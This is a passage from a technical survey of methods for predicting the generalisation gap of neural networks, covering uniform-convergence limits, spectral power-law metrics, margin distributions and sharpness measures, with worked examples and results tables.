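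Reversing the noise in every training example gives a data set on which this classifier is always wrong. Normal noise is symmetric, so the reversed set was exactly as likely to be drawn as the original. A uniform bound therefore has to cover the gap between the classifier's true error, which is near 0, and its 100% error on the reversed set, so the bound cannot be much below 1. The reversed sets cannot be dismissed as unlucky draws, because every training set is the reverse of another. Excluding one set from each pair would discard half of all training sets, and the theorem assumes that δ, the share a bound may discard, is at most a quarter.

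Something similar happens in a trained neural network. Nagarajan and Kolter placed two classes on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions and trained a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units on m points, with m between 4,000 and 65,000. Test error fell roughly as 1/√m. They then moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, again producing a data set as likely as the original, and the network misclassified every point. They conjecture that SGD finds decision boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have tiny irregularities around the training points, which loosen the bound but hardly affect the test error.

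The theorem covers two-sided bounds, which limit the difference in both directions, and the usual PAC-Bayesian bounds (on the average error of randomly drawn networks) have the same limitation. Uniform convergence might still work for networks trained with weight decay. The argument also doesn't rule out using a norm to rank networks trained on equal amounts of data. But a norm that grows with the amount of training data will rank networks in the wrong order when that amount varies.

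### Reading quality from the weights alone

Nobody can compute the margin or the Fisher-Rao norm without training data. For people who have only the weights, Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney have proposed measures based on the spectrum of each layer. For a weight matrix W with N rows, the eigenvalues λ of WᵀW/N are, up to a constant, the squared factors by which the layer stretches a set of perpendicular directions. In a randomly initialised layer, the histogram of eigenvalues ends at a sharp edge. Training usually adds a tail of much larger ones, which Martin and Mahoney describe by a power law, with density proportional to λ^−α. If α = 2, doubling the threshold halves the number of eigenvalues above it. If α = 4, it leaves only an eighth. The standard estimate from the k eigenvalues above a cut-off λ_min is

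α = 1 + k / Σ ln(λᵢ/λ_min).

The power-law exponent α depends only on ratios of eigenvalues, so it describes the shape of the spectrum and ignores its scale. According to the theory of heavy-tailed self-regularisation, a smaller α means that a layer has learned stronger correlations, and good layers have values between 2 and 6. *SETOL* (2025) uses statistical mechanics and several approximations to derive the link between α and layer quality. In *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning*, Martin (2026) argues that the best value is about 2 and that lower values indicate overfitting. A power law with α of 2 or less has no finite mean, so a few huge eigenvalues can dominate the layer. Martin describes the claim about α ≈ 2 as empirical, with supporting theoretical arguments.

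The main early evidence comes from published image classifiers. *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks* (Martin, Peng and Mahoney, 2020) compared norms with weighted α, the average over layers of α·log λ_max. Lower values went with higher accuracy in every series. The table gives R² for the reported test error on ImageNet.

| Series | Frobenius norm (log) | Spectral norm (log) | Weighted α |
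|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| ResNet | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| ResNet-1K | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| DenseNet | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

These results are less impressive than they look, because each series has only 4 to 19 networks, the lines were fitted to those same networks, and much of the variation within a series is in depth, which is easy to count. Martin and colleagues themselves advise caution in comparing very different architectures. They also predicted test accuracy rather than the gap. *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics* argues that test accuracy is the right target for users who want to know which model performs best.

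Weighted α ranked two language models in the wrong order. Lower scores should indicate better models, but OpenAI's original GPT, which Martin and colleagues describe as trained on deficient data, scored 7.01, while the better GPT2-small scored 9.62. Some of GPT's layers had unusually small norms, which lowered its score. Many of its plain α values were far above 6, a sign of its poor training. Martin and colleagues recommend weighted α for well-trained models and plain α for spotting badly trained ones, but a user may not know in advance which kind of model they have.

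In the 2020 competition networks, α showed the reverse of the spectral norm's Simpson's paradox. Martin and Mahoney found that a lower average α went with higher test accuracy among networks of equal depth, but the trend reversed when SVHN networks of all depths were pooled. Combining α and the spectral norm in weighted α removed the paradox. Martin and Mahoney conclude that scale captures large changes of architecture, while shape captures the effects of settings such as batch size.

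In *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality*, Loftus (2026) tested the second half of that conclusion on small MNIST networks. When the share of random training labels varied from 0 to 100%, α in one middle layer predicted test accuracy very well, with a leave-one-out R² of 0.984, compared with 0.149 for the best norm. When the labels were clean and the networks covered 180 combinations of width, depth, learning rate and weight decay, it predicted test accuracy poorly, with an R² of 0.167, slightly below the 0.219 of the plain Frobenius norm.

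α is hard to estimate reliably. *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025), which uses the same theory, warns that the fit is very sensitive to λ_min. In *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias* (2025), Hu, Goel and colleagues found that the shape of a matrix biases the estimate. They correct for this by sampling submatrices with a fixed ratio of rows to columns.

### Does α mean anything?

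In the harshest criticism, *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026) apply the rescaling argument to every measure in this family that depends on scale, and say that averaging over layers makes no difference. They are wrong about the average logarithm of the spectral norm, which doesn't change when one layer is multiplied by b and the next is divided by b. Their claim does hold for weighted α, unless the two layers have the same α.

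Rescaling does not change plain α, so they tested it differently. They trained 100 fully connected networks on MNIST to an average accuracy of 96.8%, and the average α of every layer was between 3.8 and 4.8. Then they reset single layers to their starting weights or replaced them with new random ones. Many networks stayed accurate when one middle layer was reset or replaced, although that layer's α moved far outside the good range of 2 to 6. Others lost most of their accuracy while α stayed around 5. Some untrained layers also had an α in the good range.

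This is strong evidence that a good α is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good network. It's weaker evidence against using α to compare ordinary downloaded networks, since few people publish networks with a layer reset. Weights certainly contain information about accuracy. *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020) reports an R² above 0.98 for predictors that use simple weight statistics. But those predictors had to learn from many networks of known accuracy, and α is supposed to work without that training.

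In *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, Wilson, Hodgkinson, Mahoney and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary downloaded networks more directly by repeating the early comparison on old and newer weights from the torchvision library. On the old VGG, ResNet and DenseNet weights, the Spearman correlation between weighted α and test accuracy was −0.87, in line with the theory. On a wider set of networks, with the weights available in May 2026, it was +0.53. The set of architectures had changed too, but even among the ResNets alone the correlation weakened from −1.00 to −0.20. Plain α had the wrong sign in both pools, at +0.54 and +0.58. Wilson and colleagues suggest that developers may have tuned the newer weights so heavily that they are over-regularised.

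Their replacement measure uses only the last layer. Apart from a constant, it is half the logarithm of the ratio between the arithmetic and geometric means of the eigenvalues, so it is lowest when the layer stretches all directions equally. Its correlation with accuracy was −0.71 on the newer image classifiers, excluding vision transformers (0.14) and networks with dropout before the last layer (0.00). For language models, it was −0.66 on six Pythia models and −0.77 on six Qwen3.5 models. Neither result is significant at the usual 5% level, which requires a correlation of about 0.89 in either direction when there are only six models.

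## Do margins on the training data predict the gap?

A margin measures how close an image is to the point where the network's answer would change. Two networks can both classify every training image correctly while one of them has small margins on many images. Researchers can measure margins in the output scores, in the input image, or in the activations, which are the numbers that one layer passes to the next.

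### From a score difference to a distance

The output margin is the one in the bound of Bartlett and colleagues, the correct label's lead over the highest other score. It is easy to compute but grows with the last layer's weights even when no answer changes. A distance does not have this problem. The input margin is the length of the smallest change δ to an image x that makes the correct label i tie with its closest rival j:

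d = min ‖δ‖₂ such that fᵢ(x + δ) = fⱼ(x + δ).

The boundary between two labels is a curved surface in thousands of dimensions, so finding the exact distance is impractical. In their 2018 study of margins, Jiang and colleagues use a first-order approximation:

d ≈ (fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)) / ‖∇fᵢ(x) − ∇fⱼ(x)‖₂.

The distance from x to the decision boundary is roughly the output margin divided by how fast that margin shrinks when x moves in the worst direction. If the correct label leads by 6 and the lead shrinks by 3 per unit of distance, the boundary is about 2 units away. Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies both numbers by 10, so the distance stays the same.

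The formula also works at a hidden layer if x is replaced with that layer's activations and the gradients are taken with respect to them. The earlier layers can then be seen as a feature extractor and the later layers as a classifier of those features.

### Why hidden margins need normalising

Margins measured at a hidden layer again depend on how the weights are scaled. Suppose a hidden layer has a single ReLU unit with activation a, the correct label's score leads by 2a − 2, and two training images have activations of 3 and 5. The lead is zero at a = 1, so the margins, measured as distances from that point, are 2 and 4. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged, but the activations become 30 and 50, the lead becomes 0.2a − 2, and the margins become 20 and 40.

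Jiang and colleagues correct for this by dividing every margin in the layer by √ν, where ν is the variance of each unit's activation over the training images, summed over the layer's units. In the example, √ν rises from 1 to 10, so the normalised margins stay at 2 and 4.

Normalising hidden margins removes differences of scale but may not make layers of different widths comparable. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, Coenraad Mouton's doctoral dissertation, examined MNIST networks with one hidden layer. As the layer grew wider, the average input margin rose but the normalised hidden margin fell. Most of the fall disappeared without the normalisation. Input margins don't need normalising because all the networks receive the same images.

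### Predicting the gap from twenty numbers

Jiang and colleagues used these margins for the best-known attempt to predict the gap with a straight-line fit. For each network, they computed the normalised margins of the correctly classified training images at the input and at three evenly spaced hidden layers. They summarised each of the four distributions with five numbers: the three quartiles, below which 25%, 50% and 75% of the margins lie, and two fences, which mark roughly where the distribution ends, ignoring outliers. They did not use the smallest margin alone because it would have depended too much on a few unusual images.

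That gives 20 statistics per network, θ₁ to θ₂₀. The predicted gap is

ĝ = b + a₁·log θ₁ + a₂·log θ₂ + … + a₂₀·log θ₂₀,

with the coefficients chosen by least squares. Taking logarithms means that the formula combines the margins by multiplication instead of addition. It also requires positive margins, which is one reason for leaving out misclassified images.

"Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions" fitted the formula to three pools of networks, published as DEMOGEN. CIFAR-100 is a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes.

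| Pool | Networks | Settings varied | Test accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-layer convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 216 | Width, batch normalisation, dropout, weight decay, augmentation | 60–90.5% | 1–35 |
| 32-layer residual, CIFAR-10 | 216 | Width, type of normalisation, learning rate, weight decay, augmentation | 83–93.5% | 6–13.5 |
| 32-layer residual, CIFAR-100 | 324 | The same, with a third learning rate | 12–73% | 1–75 |

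Some of the networks with small generalisation gaps had such heavy weight decay that they could not fit the training data. Including these networks widens the range of gaps and can inflate the correlation.

The full formula had an adjusted R² of 0.94, 0.87 and 0.97 on the three pools, and a cross-validated R² of 0.90, 0.81 and 0.96. The next table compares the full formula's adjusted R² values with those of simpler versions and older margins.

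| Statistics used | Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Residual, CIFAR-10 | Residual, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20, with logarithms | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Five moments per layer instead of quartiles and fences | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| All 20, not normalised | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| All 20, without logarithms | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| The best four of the 20 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Five from the best single layer | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.95 |
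| The best single statistic, at all four layers | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Spectrally normalised output margins | 0.73 | – | – |
| Jacobian margins at the input | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| Large-margin loss at the same four layers | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

The spectrally normalised margins come from Bartlett and colleagues' bound. Jiang and colleagues did not apply them to residual networks, where it is unclear how to choose the reference matrices. Jacobian margins estimate the distance at the input from the derivatives of the scores with respect to the image. The large-margin loss is a training penalty based on the same distance formula. Both had a negative cross-validated R² on every pool.

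Normalisation made surprisingly little difference, given that rescaling could change unnormalised margins without limit. Ordinary training apparently doesn't produce rescaling that extreme. Using several layers mattered much more, at least for the residual networks on CIFAR-10, where no single layer exceeded 0.44. The most informative layer was the last of the three hidden layers in both CIFAR-10 pools (0.86 and 0.44), but the first on CIFAR-100 (0.95, against 0.54 for the last).

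### Where the held-out data comes in

Computing the 20 statistics requires only the network and its training set, but fitting the coefficients requires networks whose gaps are already known. In each cross-validation split of the convolutional pool, the 21 coefficients were fitted to about 194 networks with gaps measured on the test set, then used to predict the gaps of the other 22 or so. The high R² therefore shows that margins contain a lot of information about the gap, but not that the gap can be predicted from them without held-out data.

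The individual coefficients are also hard to interpret. For the third quartile at the first hidden layer, the coefficient was 0.96 in the convolutional pool, 1.44 for the residual networks on CIFAR-10 and −14.3 for those on CIFAR-100. Statistics of the same distribution tend to rise and fall together, so large coefficients of opposite sign can nearly cancel. A formula fitted to one pool could still be badly wrong on another.

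Jiang and colleagues found that one set of coefficients could fit all three pools, with a cross-validated R² of 0.93. But the cross-validation split the networks at random, so each fit included networks from every pool. Testing whether the formula transfers to a new pool would require fitting it to two pools and predicting the gap in the third.

To fit the regression's coefficients on a new dataset, someone would need to train a large pool of networks on it and measure their gaps using labelled examples kept out of training. The formula could then predict the gap of another network of the same kind, but they could also measure that gap directly on the same held-out examples. The regression saves labels only if its coefficients carry over from a task where labels are plentiful.

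A rival method does not need networks whose gaps are already known. Zhang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *On Predicting Generalization using GANs*, trained a generative adversarial network on the classifier's own training set. This is an image generator trained against a second network that tries to tell its images from real ones. They used the classifier's accuracy on the generated images to predict its test accuracy. With a fitted line, the adjusted R² on the three DEMOGEN pools was 0.995, 0.981 and 0.993, higher than for margins on each pool. Without any fitting, R² was still at least 0.928. However, the generator needs plenty of data. They did not use the method on two of the competition's datasets, Oxford Flowers and Oxford Pets, partly because the training sets were too small. This is a serious limitation because setting aside labelled data for a held-out set does the most harm when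 the dataset is small.

### Ranking networks by a single margin

A margin needs no fitted coefficients if the aim is only to rank networks. Banburski, De La Torre and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Distribution of Classification Margins*, using output margins divided by the product of the layers' norms. They trained 100 convolutional networks to tell cars from birds, varying only the spread of the random starting weights. Test error was lower in networks with a larger area under the curve of sorted margins (essentially a larger average margin), and in networks with fewer images close to the smallest margin.

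This evidence is encouraging but narrow. Every network had the same architecture and hyperparameters, and the published plot of area against error averages the networks in groups of ten, which hides the scatter between individual networks. The shape of the distribution may also become less informative in long training runs. In theory, with both batch normalisation and weight decay, all training examples eventually reach the same margin, which would reduce the five statistics for a layer to one. Banburski and colleagues saw the distribution flatten when they used both.

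*When Quantum Meets AI* (2026), which extends the spectrally normalised bound to quantum neural networks, describes margin-based metrics as among the strongest predictors of generalisation. Mouton's dissertation tested how well margins predict generalisation on the 550 networks of the 2020 competition, all with a training accuracy of at least 99%.

Mouton first repeated the regression, using three hidden layers and predicting test accuracy. With all five statistics per layer, R² on left-out networks was above 0.93 on three of the eight tasks but negative on two. Adding the input layer gave an R² of about −2,200 on one task, where 20 statistics were fitted to only 21 networks. Keeping just the third quartile and upper fence made the results much more stable. The table gives R² for this smaller regression, and Kendall's τ between test accuracy and the average of three kinds of margin, which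 should be positive if a margin is useful.

| Networks and images | Test accuracy (%) | Regression R² | τ, input | τ, first hidden layer | τ, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-like, CIFAR-10 | 66.8–86.3 | 0.93 | −0.16 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Network in Network, SVHN | 70.3–95.1 | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Fully convolutional, CINIC-10, batch normalisation | 53.9–67.9 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
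| Fully convolutional, CINIC-10, no batch normalisation | 25.3–66.7 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Network in Network, Oxford Flowers | 58.4–73.9 | 0.72 | −0.24 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Network in Network, Oxford Pets | 44.8–51.8 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| VGG-like, Fashion-MNIST | 90.4–93.6 | 0.30 | −0.19 | −0.02 | 0.60 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10, augmented | 84.4–93.1 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
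| Average | | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.66 |

Input margins predicted the gap poorly overall, and on three tasks larger margins went with lower accuracy. Hidden margins did better but failed on Fashion-MNIST. The regression did worst on Fashion-MNIST and Oxford Pets. Mouton attributes this to the networks in these two tasks differing little in accuracy, which leaves little variation to predict.

How well hidden margins predict the gap also depends heavily on the layer. With the first-order formula, the average τ was 0.51 for the first hidden layer and 0.35 for the last. The first layer did far better on CINIC-10 with batch normalisation (0.80 against 0.11), but the last did better on the VGG-like CIFAR-10 networks (0.83 against 0.58). Nobody knows how to tell in advance which layer to use. *Maximize margins for robust splicing detection* (2025) tested networks that detect doctored photographs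 and found that margins at the first and last layers clearly tracked the gap across 20 image domains, but margins at the layers in between did not.

Averaging the margin over three evenly spaced layers gave a τ of only 0.37, although the regression on the same layers worked well on most tasks. Much of the regression's predictive accuracy therefore comes from the weights it learns for each layer, and learning those weights requires networks whose accuracy is already known.

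Measuring the distances more accurately helps little, so inaccurate distances are not the main problem. The first-order formula is reliable only for small margins, so Mouton also used DeepFool, an algorithm that steps towards the boundary, recomputes the distance and repeats. DeepFool took about 14 days on one graphics processor and raised the average τ for the first hidden layer from 0.51 to just 0.53.

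### Measuring only in the directions that images vary

A more likely reason that input margins fail to predict the gap is that the nearest boundary usually lies in a direction in which real images never differ. In MNIST, for example, the border pixels are always black. A network's output may change if those pixels turn slightly grey, but they never do in test images.

Mouton's constrained margins, in the last column of the table, therefore measure distance only along the few directions in which the training images vary most, their leading principal components. If these are the rows of a matrix P, the first-order distance is

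d ≈ (fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)) / ‖P(∇fᵢ(x) − ∇fⱼ(x))‖₂.

An automatic rule selected three to eight components for each dataset, out of as many as 3,072. Measuring distances more accurately with DeepFool did help for these margins, raising the average τ from 0.58 to 0.66. On the two tasks where Mouton varied the components, margins using the ten leading components predicted accuracy much better than margins using ten random ones. Adding more components gradually brought the result back to that of ordinary input margins.

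Mouton settled the constrained margins method on four tasks before trying it on four others, so the results on the second four are a fair test. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2024) compared the method with later measures on those second four tasks in *Is network fragmentation a useful complexity measure?*. Constrained margins had the highest average conditional mutual information, at 0.27. Another measure, which takes planes through three training images of one class and finds how much of each plane the network assigns to other classes, averaged 0.26.

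The exception is CINIC-10 without batch normalisation, where τ was only 0.22. *Input margins can predict generalization too* (2023), the paper that introduced constrained margins, reports that the correlation on this task rose as more components were added, peaking at 270, compared with two to five on the other development tasks. The reason is unknown. The method could also fail on data whose largest variation is unrelated to the labels. Suppose two classes differ only in one feature, which is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, while every other feature is noise with a standard deviation of 10. The leading components would run almost parallel to the boundary, so the constrained margin would be very large even though every example is 1 unit from the boundary.

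*Neural Expansion* (2026) measures margins in one direction at a time. It proves that, under a linear approximation, a larger output margin guarantees a longer interval in a given direction if the scores change at the same rate. But the theorem applies to individual inputs and does not establish how much the gap should shrink.

### When a small margin is a false alarm

An average margin can also be low for reasons that have little to do with generalisation. Mouton trained some networks with wrong labels on part of the training set and others with some of the images replaced by random noise. Both kinds of corrupted example had small margins. Wrong labels also shrank the margins of the clean images around them, which correctly signals worse generalisation. The noise images were far from all the other images and barely reduced accuracy on MNIST, but they still lowered the average margin.

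Measuring the whole decision boundary does not give a simpler rule. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) uses random sampling to estimate the volume of a thin region around the boundary. Among networks trained with different amounts of dropout, the best generalisation often occurred near a turning point of this volume, but for fully connected networks the relationship varied with the dataset and the optimiser.

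Training networks to have larger margins has not reliably reduced test error either. According to Mouton's review, Elsayed and colleagues trained networks with a penalty on small margins. The average margin grew and the networks coped better with noisy labels, but test accuracy on ordinary data did not improve significantly. Training on adversarial examples, images altered slightly to fool the network, should also increase input margins, but Tsipras and colleagues found that it consistently lowered accuracy on ordinary test images.

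## Does sensitivity to changes in the weights predict the gap?

A margin measures how much an image can change before the network's answer changes, while sharpness measures how much the training loss rises when the weights change. In 1994, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed an algorithm that searches for flat minima, where the loss is low and stays low when the weights change slightly.

The idea returned in 2016 with *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, in which Keskar and colleagues compared networks trained with different batch sizes. Large batches led to sharper minima and worse generalisation. But the batch size may have affected the two separately, so this doesn't prove that sharpness affects generalisation.

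There is a simple reason to expect a connection. The loss on new data is a slightly different function of the weights from the loss on the training data, so its minimum is in a slightly different place. If the training minimum is flat, the trained weights should still have a low loss on new data. Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, give a more precise version. Suppose a layer with weights W receives activations h, and new data changes h to h + ρAh for some matrix A. Then

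W(h + ρAh) = (W + ρWA)h,

so the change in the data has the same effect as a change in the weights. But the argument treats new data as training examples with a small, randomly rotated copy of themselves added, which is a strong assumption.

### Three ways to measure sharpness

Let ℓ(w) be the average training loss at weights w. Worst-case sharpness is the largest rise in loss within a distance ρ of the trained weights:

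max ℓ(w + ε) − ℓ(w), over all ε with ‖ε‖₂ ≤ ρ.

Average sharpness is the mean rise when every weight receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ:

E[ℓ(w + ε)] − ℓ(w), with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I).

The other approach uses the Hessian, H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to every pair of weights. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions. The slope is zero at a minimum, so for small changes

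ℓ(w + ε) − ℓ(w) ≈ ½ εᵀHε.

The worst step of length ρ follows the most curved direction and raises the loss by about ½ρ²λ_max, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, H. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ moves the weights equally in all directions on average, so it raises the loss by about ½σ²·tr(H), where tr(H) is the sum of the eigenvalues. One network can be sharper than another by the first measure but flatter by the second, as with these two invented networks of 1,000 weights each.

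| Network | Eigenvalues | Largest | Trace | Worst-case rise, ρ = 0.1 | Average rise, σ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | One of 100, the rest 0 | 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| B | All equal to 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.05 |

The Hessian H of a network with a million weights has a trillion entries, too many to compute in practice. But a program can multiply H by a vector without computing H itself. If v is a vector of random +1s and −1s, vᵀHv equals the trace of H on average, so averaging it over a few dozen such vectors gives a good estimate of the trace.

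### A bound for networks with noisy weights

Average sharpness has a close connection to PAC-Bayesian bounds, which limit the average error of randomly drawn networks. They involve two probability distributions over weights. The prior, P, must be fixed before anyone sees the training data. The posterior, Q, can depend on the data and usually consists of the trained weights plus noise. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of m training examples, every posterior satisfies

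average true error under Q ≤ average training error under Q + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ)) / (2(m − 1))].

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(Q‖P), is the average of ln(Q(v)/P(v)) over weights v drawn from Q. It measures, in nats, how far training has moved the distribution from the prior. With a divergence of 5,000 nats and 50,000 examples, the square root without the logarithmic term is √(5,000/100,000) ≈ 0.22. With δ = 0.05, that term adds about 14 nats, which raises the square root by less than 0.001. If the noisy networks get 10% of the training images wrong on average, their average true error is at most about 32%. With a divergence of 100,000 nats, the square root would be at least 1, so the bound would be vacuous.

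Flatness affects the bound through the noise. Let the prior be N(w⁰, σ²I), centred on the starting weights, and the posterior N(w, σ²I), centred on the trained ones. The logarithm of Q(v)/P(v) is then (‖v − w⁰‖² − ‖v − w‖²)/(2σ²). When v comes from the posterior, the noise adds the same amount to both squared distances on average, so it cancels and leaves

KL(Q‖P) = ‖w − w⁰‖² / (2σ²).

A network whose weights have moved a distance of 10 with σ = 0.1 has a divergence of 5,000 nats. If its minimum is flat enough to tolerate σ = 0.2 without making more training errors, the divergence falls to 1,250 nats and the square root to 0.11. The bound is therefore low if the weights have moved little and can withstand a lot of noise.

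Since σ is part of the prior, it cannot depend on the training data. It is usually chosen from at most 20,000 preset values, with the chance of failure split among them, which adds ln 20,000 ≈ 10 nats. More fundamentally, the bound covers the noisy networks and not the trained one. Extending it to the trained network requires assuming that noise does not lower the true error.

In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy obtained non-vacuous bounds by searching over many Gaussian posteriors for the one with the lowest bound. Most research on predicting the gap uses simpler measures taken from the bound's formula.

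### How much noise can a network tolerate?

In their 2019 comparison, Jiang and colleagues looked for the largest σ at which the noisy network's average training error was at most 10%. One can find it by adding noise to the weights, averaging the error over several draws, and adjusting σ until the average reaches the limit. Their PAC-Bayes measure is essentially ‖w‖²/σ². They also computed a worst-case version, using the largest perturbation that keeps the error under 10% even in the most harmful direction they could find. Using only the size of the perturbation, without the weight norm, made no significant difference.

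Adding equal noise to every weight disturbs small weights more, relative to their size, than large ones. Noise with σ = 0.1 reverses the sign of a weight of 0.01 in 46% of draws but almost never reverses that of a weight of 1. A few small but important weights could therefore make the whole network look sharp. The magnitude-aware versions perturb large weights more than small ones.

The table gives the scores for the 2,187 CIFAR-10 networks, with columns for five of the seven hyperparameters. The last row is the noisy oracle, which is the true gap plus noise of 2 percentage points.

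| Measure | Batch size | Dropout | Learning rate | Depth | Width | τ | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | 0.542 | −0.359 | 0.716 | 0.816 | 0.185 | 0.400 | 0.398 |
| Average (PAC-Bayes) | 0.526 | −0.076 | 0.705 | 0.546 | −0.086 | 0.293 | 0.360 |
| Worst-case, magnitude-aware | 0.570 | 0.148 | 0.762 | 0.824 | 0.269 | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| Average, magnitude-aware | 0.490 | −0.215 | 0.505 | 0.896 | 0.195 | 0.365 | 0.315 |
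| Noisy oracle | 0.380 | 0.657 | 0.536 | 0.717 | 0.360 | 0.714 | 0.487 |

These are good results. The magnitude-aware worst-case measure has a higher Ψ than the oracle, and all four measures track the effect of batch size, as Keskar and colleagues' experiments would suggest. But three of the four have the wrong sign for dropout. The magnitude-aware worst-case measure also has a much lower τ than the oracle (0.484 against 0.714), so it is less accurate when several hyperparameters change at once.

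The worst-case bound is always looser than the average one, yet the worst-case measure has the higher τ and the higher Ψ. The bounds therefore don't explain why these measures work as well as they do.

### Making a network sharper without changing it

The best-known objection to sharpness comes from *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017), and uses the same rescaling that causes trouble for weight norms. A ReLU network with only two weights is enough to show it:

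f(x) = b·max(0, ax).

Suppose there is one training example, with input 1 and target 1, and the loss is ½(f(1) − 1)². All positive a and b with ab = 1 give zero loss and define the same function. At these minima, the Hessian of the loss has rows (b², 1) and (1, a²), so its eigenvalues are a² + b² and 0.

| a | b | Largest eigenvalue and trace | Worst-case rise, ρ = 0.1 | Worst-case rise, relative changes |
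|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 50 | 0.011 |

Increasing b by 0.1 raises the output by a tenth in the first row and doubles it in the second. But the three networks compute the same function, so their gaps must be identical. The PAC-Bayes measure does not solve this problem, because for small noise it is roughly proportional to the squared weight norm times the trace, and that product is 4 in the first row and about 10,000 in the second.

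The last column shows one solution, the adaptive sharpness that Kwon and colleagues proposed in 2021. It limits the change to each weight in proportion to that weight's size. If a becomes a(1 + s) and b becomes b(1 + t), the output becomes (1 + s)(1 + t), which does not depend on a or b separately. All three networks therefore have the same sharpness when s and t are limited by s² + t² ≤ 0.1². The magnitude-aware measures of Jiang and colleagues use the same idea.

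Petzka and colleagues (2021) use relative flatness, which considers multiplicative changes to one layer at a time. In the example, this amounts to multiplying a layer's curvature by its squared weight, which gives b²·a² = 1 for the second layer in every row. Another option is to divide the eigenvalues by their sum, which removes the overall scale of a layer's curvature.

Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, reply that the objection fails when training includes weight decay. Rescaling leaves the loss unchanged but changes the penalty on large weights. Among all pairs with ab = 1, the penalty a² + b² is lowest when a = b = 1, so training would not stop at the sharper versions. This answers the objection well for networks trained to a minimum with enough weight decay, but it does not settle how to compare networks trained without it.

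Zhang and colleagues consider invariance to rescaling necessary but not sufficient for a good measure. Adaptive sharpness, for example, has this invariance but correlates poorly with generalisation in some tests on larger models.

### How uneven is the curvature?

Rényi sharpness measures how unevenly the curvature is spread over directions. Zhang and colleagues take the Hessian of a single layer and divide each eigenvalue by the trace, so that the results, pᵢ, add up to 1. The Rényi entropy of order q is

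R_q = ln(Σ pᵢ^q) / (1 − q),

and Rényi sharpness is −R_q. Four equal eigenvalues give a sharpness of −1.39 for any order. Eigenvalues of 97, 1, 1 and 1 give −0.06 for q = 2, so the layer counts as sharper. Multiplying a whole layer by 10 divides all of its eigenvalues by 100 and leaves the measure unchanged. (Rescaling a single unit can still change it.) The price of this invariance is that a layer with a curvature of 1,000 in every direction is exactly as flat as one with a curvature of 0.001.

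Zhang and colleagues tested Rényi sharpness on residual networks and a small vision transformer, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes. They compared networks that shared an architecture but differed in learning rate, batch size, weight decay and optimiser. They measured the gap as test loss minus training loss and estimated each layer's entropy from 1,000 or 2,000 training images. Rényi sharpness had a stronger rank correlation with the gap than the trace, the PAC-Bayes measures, and both plain and adaptive worst-case sharpness.

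However, the paper reports the correlation at whichever order q makes it highest. Choosing q this way requires knowing the gaps, so the results are too optimistic for a measure meant to work without held-out data. The worst-case measures were given a similar advantage, since the best ρ was chosen for them. The paper also offers a rule for choosing q from the shape of the spectrum. Under this rule, q is below 1 if the important eigenvalues form widely separated clusters and above 1 otherwise. The rule agreed with the best choice in 1,451 of 1,630 cases (89%), and the paper suggests 0.5 and 1.5 as default values. A fairer test would fix those values in advance and apply them to new networks.

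The theory provides little support for Rényi sharpness, so the case for it is almost entirely empirical. Their PAC-Bayesian derivation produces a term ½ ln det H, half the sum of the logarithms of the eigenvalues. In their tests, ln det H itself correlated negatively with the gap on all six tasks, from −0.20 to −0.61. To get from this term to the entropy, they set the trace aside as a constant and use the inequality Σ ln pᵢ ≤ −R_q, which is extremely loose. For 1,000 equal eigenvalues, the left side is −6,908 and the right side is −6.9.

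### Curvature and gradient noise

Takeuchi's information criterion, a formula from 1976, uses both the curvature and how much the gradient varies between examples, which suggests that curvature alone can't determine the gap.

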